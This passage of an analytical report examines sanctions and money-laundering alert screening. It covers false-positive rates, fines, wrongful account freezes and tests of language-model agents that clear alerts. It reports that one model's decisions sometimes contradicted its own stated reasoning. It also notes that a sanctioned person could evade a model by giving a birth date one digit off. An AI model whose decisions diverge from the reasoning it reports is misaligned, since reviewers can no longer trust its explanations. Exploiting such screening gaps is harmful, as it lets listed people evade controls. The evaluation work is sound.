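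On average, the whole process misses 1.4 listed people, one at the first stage and 0.4 at the second. Even a perfect reviewer could not catch the person missed at the first stage, because that customer never triggered an alert.

### Where the figure of 90 to 95 percent comes from

Software vendors often say that 90 to 95 percent of alerts are false. In February 2017, *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems* (Furst, 2017) credited the claim to a report by the accounting firm PwC. SymphonyAI, a vendor, quotes the same range from the research firm Datos Insights. Both sources are about money laundering, and neither gives a sample size or a method alongside the figure, so readers cannot check it from either one.

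In the standard process that PwC (2019) describes, a bank treats an alert as a false positive if analysts investigate it and do not consider it suspicious. A launderer with a plausible story therefore counts as a false positive, and an innocent person with odd habits may count as a true one. A sanctions alert is different, because the customer either is or is not the person on the list.

The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* has better data, from a survey of 19 large US banks. In 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or about one report for every 25 alerts. That would make about 96 percent of alerts false in PwC's sense. The ratio is rough because one report can cover several alerts and some reports start with a tip from staff. Banks that kept track said law enforcement followed up on a median of 4 percent of their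 reports, although investigators may also use a report without contacting the bank. The institute represents large banks and campaigns for lighter reporting duties, so it has an interest in showing that the system is wasteful.

A 2026 industry survey by Liminal found lower rates, with only a quarter of the banks reporting that more than 40 percent of their alerts were false positives. Better software alone can't explain so large a difference from the usual range, and the respondents may have been counting something else, such as alerts left after an automatic first pass. The usual range is plausible for large US banks in 2017, but it is more an industry convention than a measurement.

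The Bank Policy Institute reports a median true-match rate of 0.00004 percent for sanctions screening, or one in 2.5 million. Its summary does not make clear whether the banks divided true matches by the number of alerts or by the number of names and payments screened. The second seems more likely, in which case the figure does not give the share of alerts that were false.

In *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) tested an AI agent on watchlist hits from TikTok Pay, a payment service. Of 11,846 real cases, 156 were true matches. The watchlist probably covers politicians as well as people under sanctions, because its entries could include a person's position and the reason for listing. A match usually prevents the person from opening an account.

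| Data | Kind of alert | Alerts | True | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, first stage | Sanctions | 5,019 | 19 | 0.4% |
| Worked example, second stage | Sanctions | about 269 | 18 or 19 | 6.9% |
| He and colleagues | Watchlist names | 11,846 | 156 | 1.3% |
| Bank Policy Institute | Money laundering | about 16 million | 640,000 reports filed | 4% |

These real-world figures don't show how many listed people or launderers the systems missed. To measure that, a bank has to plant test cases, as Huyut did, or wait for a mistake to come to light.

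### What missed matches have cost

On 11 August 2026, OFSI fined Citibank's London branch £4.73 million, about thirty times the Bank of Scotland penalty. Most of the breaches happened between February and November 2022, when the UK was adding many Russian names to its list. OFSI found that these additions had put significant strain on the bank's handling of alerts, and that delays in review and escalation, along with some human errors, appeared to have contributed to the breaches. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Citi Fine Warns Firms To Stress-Test Sanctions Controls* concluded that OFSI will punish serious breaches even if they are unintentional.

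The case also suggests that false positives can lead to missed matches. When a true alert is queued behind thousands of false ones, the bank can breach sanctions before anyone opens it. Up to a point, then, a bank that cuts its false positives may also miss fewer listed people.

Other failures happen before the screening tool raises an alert. In 2019 Apple paid OFAC $466,912 to settle a case that began when its tool failed to match "SIS DOO", a Slovenian software company in Apple's records, with "SIS d.o.o." on the sanctions list.

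The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined Starling Bank £29 million in October 2024. Sanctions screening was central to the case, although Zyphe, a compliance vendor, lists the fine among penalties for poor transaction monitoring. The FCA found that, since 2017, Starling's software had compared customers with only a fraction of the official sanctions list, so no human or AI reviewing its alerts could have made up for the missing names.

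The other two penalties on Zyphe's list do concern anti-money-laundering controls. The US Financial Crimes Enforcement Network fined TD Bank $1.3 billion in October 2024, and the FCA fined Monzo £21 million in July 2025. Such fines are usually for years of weak controls, so dividing them by the number of missed launderers would not give a meaningful cost per miss.

Fines also affect how banks treat customers who have done nothing wrong. In *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century*, Court (2026) told Congress on behalf of the Bank Policy Institute that penalties for inadvertent omissions lead banks to file many low-value reports. Court also said that inconsistent supervision has led banks to label ordinary customers "high risk" and often to drop them. This is a lobbyist's account, but it fits the one-sided penalties that banks face.

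### A car dealer and a terrorist list

In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a Nissan in California. The dealer ordered a credit report from TransUnion, which included a warning that his name matched one on OFAC's list. A salesman told Ramirez that he was on a "terrorist list" and would not sell to him, so his wife bought the car in her own name. Ramirez later cancelled a family holiday in Mexico. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. Checking birth dates would probably have ruled him out as a match.

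Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files had carried such an alert during a seven-month period. A jury awarded them more than $60 million, which an appeals court cut to about $40 million. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that most of them could not recover damages in federal court. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses, and the majority accepted that this had harmed them in much the same way as defamation. It held that the other 6,332 suffered no concrete harm, because nobody had shown that TransUnion sent their alerts to anyone. The dissenters thought that wrongly labelling people as potential terrorists, in breach of a duty the company owed to each of them, was harm enough.

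The case concerned a credit bureau and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, so it does not establish what banks owe when they stop the wrong payment. A customer who cannot access their money has clearly lost something. But the ruling makes it harder to sue in federal court over a false flag that is on file but has not yet caused visible harm, even though an AI agent might read that flag years later and act on it.

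### Mule accounts in Thailand

The largest recent disputes over false positives concern stolen money rather than sanctions. Scammers move the money through mule accounts, which people open, lend or sell for the purpose. Scammers also spend it, so some reaches shopkeepers who don't know where it came from.

Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* (2025) reports that Thai authorities followed scam money from account to account and froze every account it had touched, including those of street vendors. An assistant governor of the central bank explained that victims take about 20 hours on average to notice and report a scam. By then the money has moved on, so the authorities "cast a wide net" to recover what they can.

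It is unclear how many innocent people had their accounts suspended. The Phuket Express (2025) wrote that Thai banks had suspended over a million accounts since July 2025, or three million according to some reports, and that 177,000 were confirmed mule accounts. That would leave at least 823,000 unconfirmed, though some of these may also be mule accounts. Officials reported about 10,000 suspensions in the week of 7 to 11 September, according to The Nation Thailand's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025). Pattaya Mail's *Bank of Thailand speeds up account unfreezing* (2025) gives the same number as a weekly average for the month. At that rate, banks would have suspended only about 110,000 accounts between July and mid-September. Either they suspended far more accounts in the earlier weeks, or the two counts measure different things.

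The Nation Thailand also reports that officials reviewed just over 100 cases from 14 September and unblocked only 11, because most of the others had a direct link to the fraudulent money trail. Such a link does not prove guilt, since a vendor who sold lunch to a scammer would have one too. More than 1,300 people asked a government centre to unblock their accounts, but only 300 supplied the details it needed, so the centre did not examine the rest.

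The harm spread to people whose accounts still worked. Some shops refused transfers, and queues formed at cash machines. Thairath Online's *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September 2025* (2026) reports that the central bank later attributed that month's unusual withdrawals to fear of the freezes. A calculation that counts only the people flagged leaves out this harm.

The authorities promised to review appeals within hours and to notify customers by text message or in their banking apps. They also said that banks would hold only the suspect sum, for at most seven days. But missed mule accounts harm innocent people too, and Thailand was recording over 1,000 new fraud cases a day. Thairath Online's *Government Advances Crackdown on Mule Accounts to Expedite Victims Refunds via AMLO* (2026) describes stricter rules that the government was considering in August 2026. Once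 the authorities identified someone as a mule, every bank would suspend all that person's accounts, so one wrong identification would cut a person off from every bank. Banks would also freeze some high-risk accounts before any victim had complained. A spokeswoman acknowledged that this might affect innocent citizens.

### Frozen over 36,000 rupees

India traces stolen money in a similar way. *Problem With CFCFRMS*, an article by the lawyer Kushwaha (2026) in LiveLaw, describes an architecture firm in Kochi whose bank put a hold on more than 1.35 million rupees in two of its accounts. Kushwaha says each fraud complaint starts an automated search that marks the disputed money from one account to the next, after which there is "no human intervention". Kushwaha also says this catches thousands of unconnected account holders every day, but gives no source for the number.

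A student told the Delhi High Court (2026) that his bank had frozen his whole account over a credit of 21,674 rupees, which he said was payment for decoration work by his mother. In a case reported by SCC Online (2026), police told banks to hold just over eight million rupees belonging to the jeweller Malabar Gold because third parties had accused one of its customers of fraud. Nobody had filed a complaint against the jeweller.

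Ritesh Yadav, who supplies building materials, received 36,000 rupees in a disputed transaction. Police in another state had his account frozen, and the freeze spread to his accounts at other banks, so he could not pay suppliers. *Allahabad High Court Directs Banks To Follow MHA SOP For Frozen Accounts* (Upadhyay, 2026) reports that the court told the bank to hold 36,000 rupees and release the rest. The court accepted that police must act fast against fraud, but it saw nothing connecting his other money to the alleged offence. It also repeated an earlier ruling that police must specify the amount they want held.

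The same court said it had been flooded with such petitions. A second high court has issued guidelines against "indiscriminate" freezes, according to *Rajasthan High Court Issues Guidelines To Combat Blanket Freezing Of Bank Accounts* (Prasad, 2026). *Allahabad High Court Asks Centre To Find Solution To Indefinite Freezing* (Upadhyay, 2026) reports that in November the Allahabad court asked the central government to find a solution for people whose accounts stay frozen indefinitely after criminals misuse their details.

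Court cases overrepresent people who can afford a lawyer and have a compelling story, so they don't give an error rate. Better figures may follow, since The Pioneer's *SC gives RBI four weeks to frame SOP on cyber fraud accounts* (2026) reports that India's Supreme Court has asked for the number of grievances registered and resolved, by state and by bank.

### Whose names raise the alerts

In sanctions screening, a person's chance of a false alert depends mainly on how many list entries resemble their name, which an average rate doesn't show. Suppose that in the bank with a million customers, 50,000 people have names that are common on the lists, and the software wrongly flags 8 percent of them and about 0.1 percent of everyone else. The overall false positive rate is still 0.5 percent, but 5 percent of customers receive about 80 percent of the false alerts. These numbers are invented. The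 real gap is unknown because banks rarely publish figures by origin of name.

It is easier to predict whose names will produce more false matches. The lists contain many Arabic, Persian and Russian names, and Pakistan's list adds many South Asian ones. Some of these names, such as Khalid Mehmood, which two listed men share, are also very common among people who have nothing to do with sanctions. Dates of birth may not separate such people either. Authorities in several countries record 1 January as the birthday of refugees who have no birth certificate, so a match on that date is weaker evidence than it seems.

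Transliteration also causes missed matches. Huyut's fuzzy matching, for example, missed almost a third of the listed people whose Arabic names had Turkish spellings. The same software can therefore flag innocent people who have common Arabic names while missing people who are on the list.

Broadening the search reduces missed matches but increases false positives. When Huyut added the search based on embeddings, it found 22 more of the 1,200 listed customers but raised alerts on about 500 more innocent ones. The sample was synthetic and full of namesakes, so a bank would see a different ratio. To reduce both errors, a bank needs better information about the people it flags, such as a full birth date, an identity number or the name in its original script. It should also compare both error rates across groups of names, which is a recommendation based on this evidence rather than an existing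 rule.

### Weighing one error against the other

Decision theory offers a simple rule for choosing between two errors. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged customer really is the listed person. Let C_wrong be the cost of freezing an innocent customer and C_miss the cost of clearing a listed one. Freezing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_wrong, and clearing has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. Freezing is therefore cheaper when:

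*p* × C_miss > (1 − *p*) × C_wrong

Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p*\* = C_wrong ÷ (C_wrong + C_miss)

If a wrongful freeze costs £2,000 and a miss costs £200,000, the threshold *p*\* is about 1 percent. In the worked example, an average first-stage alert has a 0.4 percent chance of being a true match, so the bank should clear it. An average second-stage alert has a 6.9 percent chance, so the bank should freeze the account. That would mean freezing the accounts of all 269 customers, about 250 of whom are innocent.

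The result depends on whose costs go into the formula. A wrongful freeze may cost the customer £2,000 in missed rent and lost work but the bank only £50 in staff time. If the bank counts only its own £50, *p*\* drops to 0.025 percent, and under the formula it should freeze accounts even on unreviewed alerts, including those of about 5,000 innocent people along with the 19 listed ones.

Strict liability limits the formula in a more basic way, because a payment to a listed customer is a breach however sensible the decision looked. Using the formula may even make the bank's position worse. In the Bank of Scotland case, OFSI treated the bank's reasonable cause to suspect a breach from 20 February as an aggravating factor. If a bank's records showed that it saw a 5 percent chance of a true match and decided to pay anyway, the bank would have documented its own suspicion.

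A low threshold also does not make a freeze lawful, because a customer with a 2 percent chance of being a designated person is almost certainly somebody else. A bank that reported such an account to OFAC as blocked would be telling OFAC something it believed to be false.

*p* is also hard to know. A match score of 0.98 is not a 98 percent probability, as the two Khalid Mehmoods show, and a bank with few true matches has little data for converting scores into probabilities. The formula is therefore more useful for deciding which alerts to check first, and how thoroughly, than for deciding which accounts to freeze.

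### Why a short hold changes the sum

So far the bank has had only two choices, but it can also place a hold and find out more. Suppose the check costs C_check, always gives the right answer, and delays an innocent customer at a cost of C_hold. The expected cost of holding is then:

C_check + (1 − *p*) × C_hold

If the check costs £60, the delay costs £40 and the two errors cost the amounts given earlier, holding is cheaper than clearing when *p* is above 0.05 percent and cheaper than freezing when *p* is below 97 percent. Nearly every doubtful alert falls between those values, where the bank does best to wait and check.

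Real checks are sometimes wrong, which narrows the range. The harm from delay matters more because it grows over time. A day's wait for a furniture shipment may do almost no harm, while a day without wages may mean a missed rent payment. Once C_hold reaches C_wrong, the hold does the customer as much damage as a wrongful freeze. Yadav's case shows how that can happen when a restriction has no deadline and nobody is looking for the fact that would end it.

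How long a hold should last depends on who has to supply the missing information. A customer can send a photo of an identity card within minutes, so a hold over a name match can often be very short. Evidence that a transfer came from a scam may have to come from the victim. Victims in Thailand take 20 hours on average to report a scam, so a one-hour hold would usually expire too soon.

For suspected stolen money, a bank can often hold the disputed sum and leave the rest of the account usable, as the Allahabad court ordered. For a possible sanctions match on the customer, the bank has to hold everything the customer has there, because a true match would freeze all of it. This wider hold does more harm per hour, so the bank should check these matches first.

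An agent that places a hold should set an expiry time and state what information it is waiting for, such as an identity number or a reply from the sender's bank. No general rule requires this, but without both, the agent cannot tell whether waiting longer is worth the burden on the customer.

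## Language models that clear alerts

Most alerts never need a hold, because a level-1 analyst can clear them from information already on file. Under the written policy, clearing an alert requires clear evidence that the customer is not the listed person. Pairwise matching studies test an easier task, judging whether two records probably describe the same person.

If a bank has no identity number for an innocent customer named Khalid Mehmood, the better guess is that he and the person on the sanctions list are different people. But nothing on file proves it, so the analyst has to escalate the alert. A language model that guesses well may therefore still clear alerts it should have escalated.

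### Three models against a rule

Huyut, who works at a Turkish bank, knew of no earlier public test of whether language models can make this decision safely. Turkish banks must keep their main computer systems in the country, so Huyut chose open models, which a bank can run on its own machines. Huyut pre-registered the experiment, fixing the hypotheses and statistical tests before running the models on the study data.

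The 12,200 synthetic customers, screened against 7,103 UK and EU list entries, included 1,200 listed people. Their names appeared in six forms: exactly as listed, as an alias, in a Turkish spelling of an Arabic or a Cyrillic name, with the words reordered or a part missing, or with typing errors. Half had the listed birth date, and the other half had a date with a small discrepancy that the policy tolerates, such as a swapped day and month.

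The other 11,000 customers were innocent. Some were namesakes of a listed person, born at least five years earlier or later. Others, whom Huyut calls near-name customers, had a listed person's birth date but a different but similar-looking family name. The rest were a general population.

A fuzzy name search flagged 1,117 of the listed people and 1,653 innocent ones. Each model then received every alert separately and returned a judgement on the name, another on the birth date, a decision, and a reason. If the software could not read a reply, it escalated the alert. For comparison, a simple rule cleared an alert if the birth date conflicted with every date on the entry and escalated it otherwise.

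| Method | Innocent people sent to level 2, per 1,000 customers | Listed people wrongly cleared, as first reported | Listed people wrongly cleared, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate everything | 135.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Date rule | 24.4 | 1.8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 16.9 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 7.0 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.6 | 1.5% | 1.6% |

The percentages are shares of the listed people whom the search flagged. A stricter rule, which escalated only exact birth-date matches, wrongly cleared about half of these listed people and sent as many innocent people to level 2 as the date rule did.

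All three models reduced the work at level 2. The date rule escalated 298 innocent customers, while Gemma escalated only 7. The difference came from the near-name customers. Their dates match, so a date rule cannot clear them, but a model can detect that their family names are different.

A real bank would probably save less this way, at least on list entries with a full birth date. Few innocent customers have both a similar name to a listed person and the same birth date, but Huyut created such customers on purpose. The models might save more on entries without a birth date, where the rule would have to escalate everyone, but Huyut left those entries out.

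### The data error that reversed the result

A model passed the planned safety test if its miss rate was at most two percentage points above the date rule's, after allowing for chance. All three passed. But the date rule had missed 20 people. It should have missed none, because Huyut had not meant to give any listed customer a conflicting birth date.

Huyut traced the misses to the program that created the customers. The program sometimes changed one digit of the day of birth to produce a small discrepancy. If the result was zero or above 28, it used the 18th instead. A listed person born on the 30th could therefore become a customer born on the 18th, which counts as a conflict under the policy. This affected 21 customers, 20 of whom had triggered an alert.

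The policy required clearing those 20 people. The rule did so, and the test counted each one as a miss. DeepSeek and Gemma escalated all 20 and Qwen escalated 19, which the test counted as successes. Without the faulty records, the rule missed nobody and the models missed 1.6 to 2.2 percent. Allowing for chance, the true gap could be as large as 2.5 to 3.2 percentage points, depending on the model, so none of them passed.

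That removes the only evidence that the models were safe enough by the standard Huyut had set in advance, though it doesn't prove that any model is more than two points worse than the rule. Huyut published both analyses, and the error was discovered only because the rule's correct result was already known. A bank that tests a model on its own alerts could include such a rule to catch similar errors.

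The rule missed no listed customers because, after the correction, none of them had a conflicting birth date. A sanctioned person whose forged passport gave a false birth date would get past it every time.

### How each model failed

DeepSeek wrongly cleared 21 listed people, 20 of whom had a small date discrepancy. In 18 cases it labeled the dates as conflicting, although such differences do not count under the policy in its prompt. Smith and colleagues found the same weakness in other models when they compared whole records.

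Gemma wrongly cleared 17 cases. In 11 of them, it treated a changed word order or a typing error as a different name. Gemma also sent the fewest innocent people to level 2. Both results depended on how readily it classified two names as different.

Qwen wrongly cleared 24 alerts, and in 17 of those cases its decision contradicted its own assessment. It usually judged that the name was a variant of the listed one and that the dates were compatible, then cleared the alert even though the policy requires escalation in such cases. Huyut notes that a reviewer who read only the reason would find a correct analysis, even though the decision was wrong.

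These contradictions would be easy to overlook in an average, because across all alerts every model's decisions followed its own assessments at least 98.6 percent of the time. All three models also judged the birth date correctly in more than 98 percent of alerts. That is good for a language model, but a few lines of ordinary code can compare two dates without errors.

The name search did more damage than any of the models. It missed 83 listed people before any alerts reached a model, and 62 of them had Turkish spellings of Arabic names. A bank with many customers with such names would gain more from a better search than from a better model at level 1.

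### A fixed date check with a model for the names

Huyut proposes a hybrid that uses the better method for each part of the decision. Ordinary code would compare the birth dates, and the language model would assess only the name. The system could clear an alert on the name alone only if the model's confidence was high and the customer's name was not close to a transliteration of the listed one. The system would also escalate any alert where the model's decision contradicted its own assessment.

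Huyut did not test this, but the recorded errors allow a rough estimate. The fixed date check would have prevented 18 of DeepSeek's misses, 6 of Qwen's and 6 of Gemma's. The consistency check would have caught Qwen's other 17 contradictions. Of the 1,097 listed people, DeepSeek would then have missed 3, Qwen 1 and Gemma 11, or between 0.1 and 1 percent.

This estimate is probably too favourable, because the hybrid was designed to fix faults found in the same data used for the estimate. A model asked only about the name might also answer differently, and the confidence requirement would send some innocent people back to level 2. Still, the hybrid is the most promising design from the experiment, and a bank could test it cheaply. The models needed only about 700 tokens (word fragments) per alert, and the typical reply took between 1.4 and 9.4 seconds.

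Huyut's models were moderately sized and ran with reasoning mode switched off, so stronger models may make fewer of these mistakes. The date comparison should still stay in ordinary code, because a better model would not improve it.

### ARIA, an agent that asks for help

Huyut's models had to decide every alert from one fixed policy. ARIA, the agent that He and colleagues built and TikTok Pay now uses for its watchlist checks, can ask a compliance expert when it is unsure and keeps the answer for later cases. It handles an alert in five steps:

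1. The agent compares the customer with the watchlist entry and makes a preliminary decision, with reasons.
2. It answers a set of questions about that decision. What evidence supports it? What has the agent assumed? Does it know the relevant rule? Has it seen similar cases?
3. From its answers it rates its confidence as high, moderate or low.
4. If the rating is moderate or low, and it has not used up its allowance of questions, it puts a specific question to an expert.
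5. It stores the expert's answer as a dated rule or example and looks for older rules that the answer contradicts.

In one invented example, the customer is Li Xiaoming and the listed person is Li Xiao Ming, with the same birth date. The agent has a rule that spacing in Chinese names doesn't matter, so it proposes a match. But the entry gives no nationality, and the agent has no rule for that. It rates its confidence as moderate and asks the expert for the right answer and the policy on missing nationalities.

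In another example, the agent has stored a rule that Chinese names must match exactly in pinyin, the standard Latin spelling. An expert then says that small variations such as "Zhang" and "Zang" are acceptable if other details match. The agent marks the old rule as superseded and links it to the new one. If the expert's answer is ambiguous, the agent asks whether the old rule still applies in some cases.

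To choose which stored rules to use on a new case, ARIA multiplies three numbers:

score = validity × e^(−λ × age) × relevance

Validity is 1 for a current rule, 0 for a superseded one and a value in between for a rule that may be outdated. Age is the time since an expert last confirmed the rule, and λ sets how quickly old rules lose weight. This decay makes sense for working habits that change often, but a legal requirement does not lose force just because no expert has confirmed it recently. A bank that copied this design should exempt legal requirements from the decay.

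ARIA used GPT-4o to review 11,846 TikTok Pay cases, 156 of which were true matches. When it could send experts up to 1,000 questions, it found 89 percent of the true matches and correctly cleared 80 percent of the innocent people. With no limit, it sent 3,121 questions, about one for every four cases, and those figures rose to 94 and 88 percent. Without expert help, GPT-4o found 71 percent of the true matches and correctly cleared 65 percent of the innocent people.

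The questions clearly helped, but it is less clear that the self-questioning did. Without that step, and with 100 questions allowed, the agent found 127 true matches instead of 130, a difference that could be due to chance. Having the experts give only the right answer, without rules or explanations, reduced the number of true matches by six. Both changes also led the agent to flag more innocent people.

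ARIA missed 9 of the 156 true matches even when it could ask unlimited questions. Its confidence in those cases was presumably high, since it could have asked about any of them. If an agent escalates only low-confidence cases, escalation gives no protection against high-confidence errors.

People took about 12 minutes per case, while ARIA averaged 0.41 minutes when it could ask experts unlimited questions. If that includes the experts' time, they spent at most about a minute and a half on each question. He et al. explain that answering a question is much quicker than reviewing a case from scratch, but may be less thorough. They also warn that the method depends on the experts answering accurately. A wrong answer would do more harm than in ordinary review because the agent would also apply it to later cases.

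### Why a high agreement rate means little

Vendors often report how frequently their agents agree with human investigators. SymphonyAI's *90% reduction in manual effort* (2026) describes a trial at an unnamed US financial institution in which agents agreed with investigators in over 98 percent of cases and removed 99 percent of false positives.

In He and colleagues' data, 98.7 percent of the cases were false matches. A program that cleared every case without reading it would have agreed with the experts 98.7 percent of the time and removed every false positive, but it would also have let through every true match. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

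| Method | True matches missed, of 156 | Innocent people flagged, of 11,690 | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without help | 46 | about 4,050 | 65% |
| ARIA, 1,000 questions | 17 | about 2,310 | 80% |
| ARIA, 3,121 questions | 9 | about 1,390 | 88% |
| Clear everything | 156 | 0 | 98.7% |

If *b* is the share of alerts that are true, the general formula is:

agreement = *b* × share of true alerts escalated + (1 − *b*) × share of false alerts cleared

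When *b* is about 1 percent, the first term hardly affects the result, so agreement depends almost entirely on how many false alerts the agent clears.

SymphonyAI's agents may well be good, since they researched the people behind each alert and passed a case to a person when they could not find enough evidence. But 98 percent agreement on 10,000 alerts allows for 200 disagreements, and if 1.3 percent of the alerts were true, those disagreements could include all 130 or so true matches. To rule that out, a buyer needs to know how many true matches the trial contained and what the agents did with each one. The agreement rate also counts a case as a success when the agents and the investigators both wrongly clear a listed person.

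A bank's own history usually contains too few true matches to show how often an agent would miss one. If an agent misses none of *n* true matches, its real miss rate could still be as high as roughly 3 ÷ *n*, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. In the earlier example of a bank with a million customers, an agent that caught all 19 true matches could still have a miss rate as high as about 15 percent. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 true matches with no misses, which is more than most banks have unless they plant artificial ones.

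### What banks let agents do

Most of the named banks use these systems to gather evidence, draft text or recommend a decision. First National Bank of Omaha (FNBO), which has $34.6 billion in assets, uses one agent for sanctions alerts and another for extra checks on higher-risk customers. *FNBO Seizes the Agentic AI Advantage*, a case study by the vendor, Nasdaq Verafin, describes the main benefit as collecting information from many systems so that every investigator starts from the same point. It also reports that the time spent on both kinds of work fell by half and that staff used the saved time for deeper analysis. *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime* (Crosman, 2026) reports the same figure from the bank.

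In Nasdaq Verafin's *Agentic AI Workforce*, an FNBO officer also says the bank's quality checks found that the agents identified "100% of cases requiring further review". This measure is more useful than agreement because it covers the cases an agent must not clear. How much the result shows depends on the number of such cases, which the officer doesn't give.

The technology company FIS is building an anti-money-laundering agent with Anthropic, and BMO and Amalgamated Bank are helping to develop it. According to FIS (2026), the agent will assemble the evidence when a case opens, compare it with known patterns of crime and put the riskiest cases first, while investigators make every decision. FIS says it will judge the agent on cost per case, low-value manual work and review time. These all measure effort, so a bank would also need to measure the error rate.

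Two older systems came from the supplier Silent Eight. Standard Chartered's *We've partnered with regulatory technology firm Silent Eight* describes one that learns from analysts' past decisions and recommends a true or false match, with a written explanation. FF News' *Silent Eight Announces Expansion of Partnership with HSBC* reports that HSBC expanded its contract to include "Automated Alert Closure" for payments, which goes further by resolving alerts in real time. Software that learns from past decisions can remove a lot of routine work, but it may also learn the analysts' mistakes.

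Full automation is now a standard product. Nasdaq Verafin (2026) announced in June that its agents would be able to close false positives from start to finish and show staff only the alerts that need a closer look. Each bank can choose how much human review to keep. The company says that more than 650 institutions use its agents and that the sanctions agent cuts review work by up to 90 percent. FNBO and an unnamed credit union with $20 billion in assets each report a 50 percent reduction, which is probably a better guide for buyers.

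Agents also write reports on where clients' wealth comes from. Finextra's *Bank of Singapore deploys agentic AI tool* says that using one cut the time the bank's relationship managers take to prepare these reports from ten days to one hour.

*Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that drafts suspicious activity reports. Separate agents look for particular kinds of crime, search outside sources, write the draft and check it, and an investigator then edits the result. The researchers had first tried simply giving case data to a language model. On complex cases, the model invented transactions and conversations even when told not to add anything, and correcting the drafts took up all the time saved.

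Six investigators rated the new system's drafts on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating for efficiency was 3.06, close to the midpoint, which suggests the investigators found the drafts moderately helpful. Naik and colleagues divided the average ratings by five and report that the drafts were 70 percent complete and saved around 61 percent of the time. The 61 percent figure is therefore not a measurement of hours saved.

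### The case for letting an agent clear alone

Banks already let software clear customers without human review whenever a name search scores below the threshold. In Huyut's experiment, the threshold let through 83 listed people, while the worst of the three models wrongly cleared 25. A bank that trusts a crude formula to clear nearly all of its customers needs a reason not to let a more accurate system clear some of the rest.

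Automatic clearing can also make a wider search practical. Banks keep their thresholds high partly because analysts cannot handle more alerts. Huyut's added embedding search flagged about 500 more innocent customers, but Gemma still sent only about 7 innocent people to level 2. With the faulty records excluded, Gemma with the wider search escalated roughly 1,100 listed people, about as many as the date rule did with the narrower search, but the rule also sent 298 innocent people to level 2. If the hybrid removed even some of Gemma's errors, the bank would catch more listed people with far less work.

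Speed also matters because delays in reviewing alerts appear to have contributed to Citibank's breaches in 2022, and a decision in seconds helps innocent customers whose payments are stuck. SymphonyAI's client had been spending 100 minutes or more on some alerts. Fifty AI agents working at once handled over 300 an hour, or about ten minutes per alert.

Human analysts make mistakes too, so it would be unfair to compare an agent with a perfect one. A human misreading was central to the Bank of Scotland case, and someone who clears hundreds of false alerts for every true one is likely to lose concentration. Huyut did not test human analysts, and the experts in He and colleagues' study score 100 percent on everything, presumably because their decisions were used as the correct answers. Neither study therefore shows that people miss fewer than 2 percent of listed customers.

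Finally, a bank can redo an agent's work. If it discovers that a model mishandles transposed dates, it can run a corrected version on every alert from the past year within days, which it could not ask its analysts to do.

Standard Chartered describes the general approach as "autonomous by default" execution, with people setting the limits and stepping in deliberately. This is a reasonable goal for level-1 alerts, but there is still disagreement about whether the evidence is good enough yet, and for which alerts.

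### Where the case falls short

A model's mistakes follow a pattern. Almost all the people DeepSeek wrongly cleared had a small date discrepancy, so a sanctioned person who knew this could exploit it by giving a birth date that was one digit off. Analysts' mistakes vary from person to person, so someone whom one analyst wrongly clears may be caught by the next. If hundreds of banks used the same model, the same trick could work at all of them. Moving the date check into ordinary code removes this weakness, but the model may have others that the bank hasn't found.

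The comparison with the name search is also less favourable than it looks, because a bank that wrongly dismisses an alert has a record of having seen a sign of a problem, whereas it has no such sign for a customer whose score falls below the threshold. OFSI could hold that record against the bank, as it did in the Bank of Scotland case. There is still a case for a wider search, because missing a listed person is also a breach.

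The law may also limit how much of this work a bank can automate. KPMG's *Mind the gaps*, based on interviews with 20 compliance leaders at US banks, reports that agents already eliminate 80 to 90 percent of false sanctions alerts, but also that regulators will not accept AI as the final actor on a case. If the first claim is right, either a person signs off each eliminated alert or the second claim is too broad. KPMG cites no rule for the second claim, and it sells a service that supplies human investigators. The one interviewee quoted on the point was talking about suspicious activity reports, where someone has to judge a customer's behaviour. HSBC's contract and Nasdaq Verafin's product suggest that at least some banks believe they are allowed to close sanctions alerts automatically.

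From 10 July 2027, an EU regulation will require "meaningful human intervention" in certain automated decisions, such as whether to accept or keep a customer. Huyut points out that if clearing an alert counts as one of these decisions, a model that sends fewer alerts to people also provides less of the human intervention that the regulation requires. Huyut therefore wants people to review a sample of the cleared alerts, because the dangerous errors are among them.

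A test result applies only to the version of the agent that the bank tested. ARIA keeps learning from experts' answers, so its rules in June may differ from those the bank tested in March. A model that does not learn from use can also change if an outside supplier updates it.

The evidence supports basing an agent's permission to clear an alert on the reason for clearing it. An agent can reasonably clear an alert alone when ordinary code finds that a reliable birth date or a lifelong identity number doesn't match the listed person's. When the only reason is a model's judgement that two names differ, a person should confirm it until the bank has tested the model with enough planted records of listed people, in each script and spelling its customers use, to know how many the model misses. The bank should repeat that test whenever the model, the policy or the stored rules change. These limits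 are recommendations, and no existing rule sets them.

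## Due process and the Canadian freezes of 2022

A bank can identify a customer correctly and still treat that customer unfairly. The order behind the freeze may be unlawful, the customer may have no way to answer it, or the freeze may leave the customer without money for this week's food. Due process protects against such problems. Canada provided few of these protections in February 2022, when it ordered banks to freeze the accounts of people taking part in certain protests.

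### What a frozen customer is owed

No single law defines due process for a frozen account. The eight parts in this table are a working definition based on court rulings and sanctions laws.

| Part | What the customer needs | Can it wait until after the freeze? |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful authority | A valid law that covers this person and this account | No |
| Notice | To learn who froze the account and under which law | Yes, until the money is secure |
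| Reasons | To know what they are supposed to have done, or whom the bank takes them for | Yes, but they should come with the notice |
| Chance to answer | A way to send evidence to somebody who will read it | Yes |
| Independent review | A decision by someone who did not order the freeze and can end it | Yes, if it comes while it can still help |
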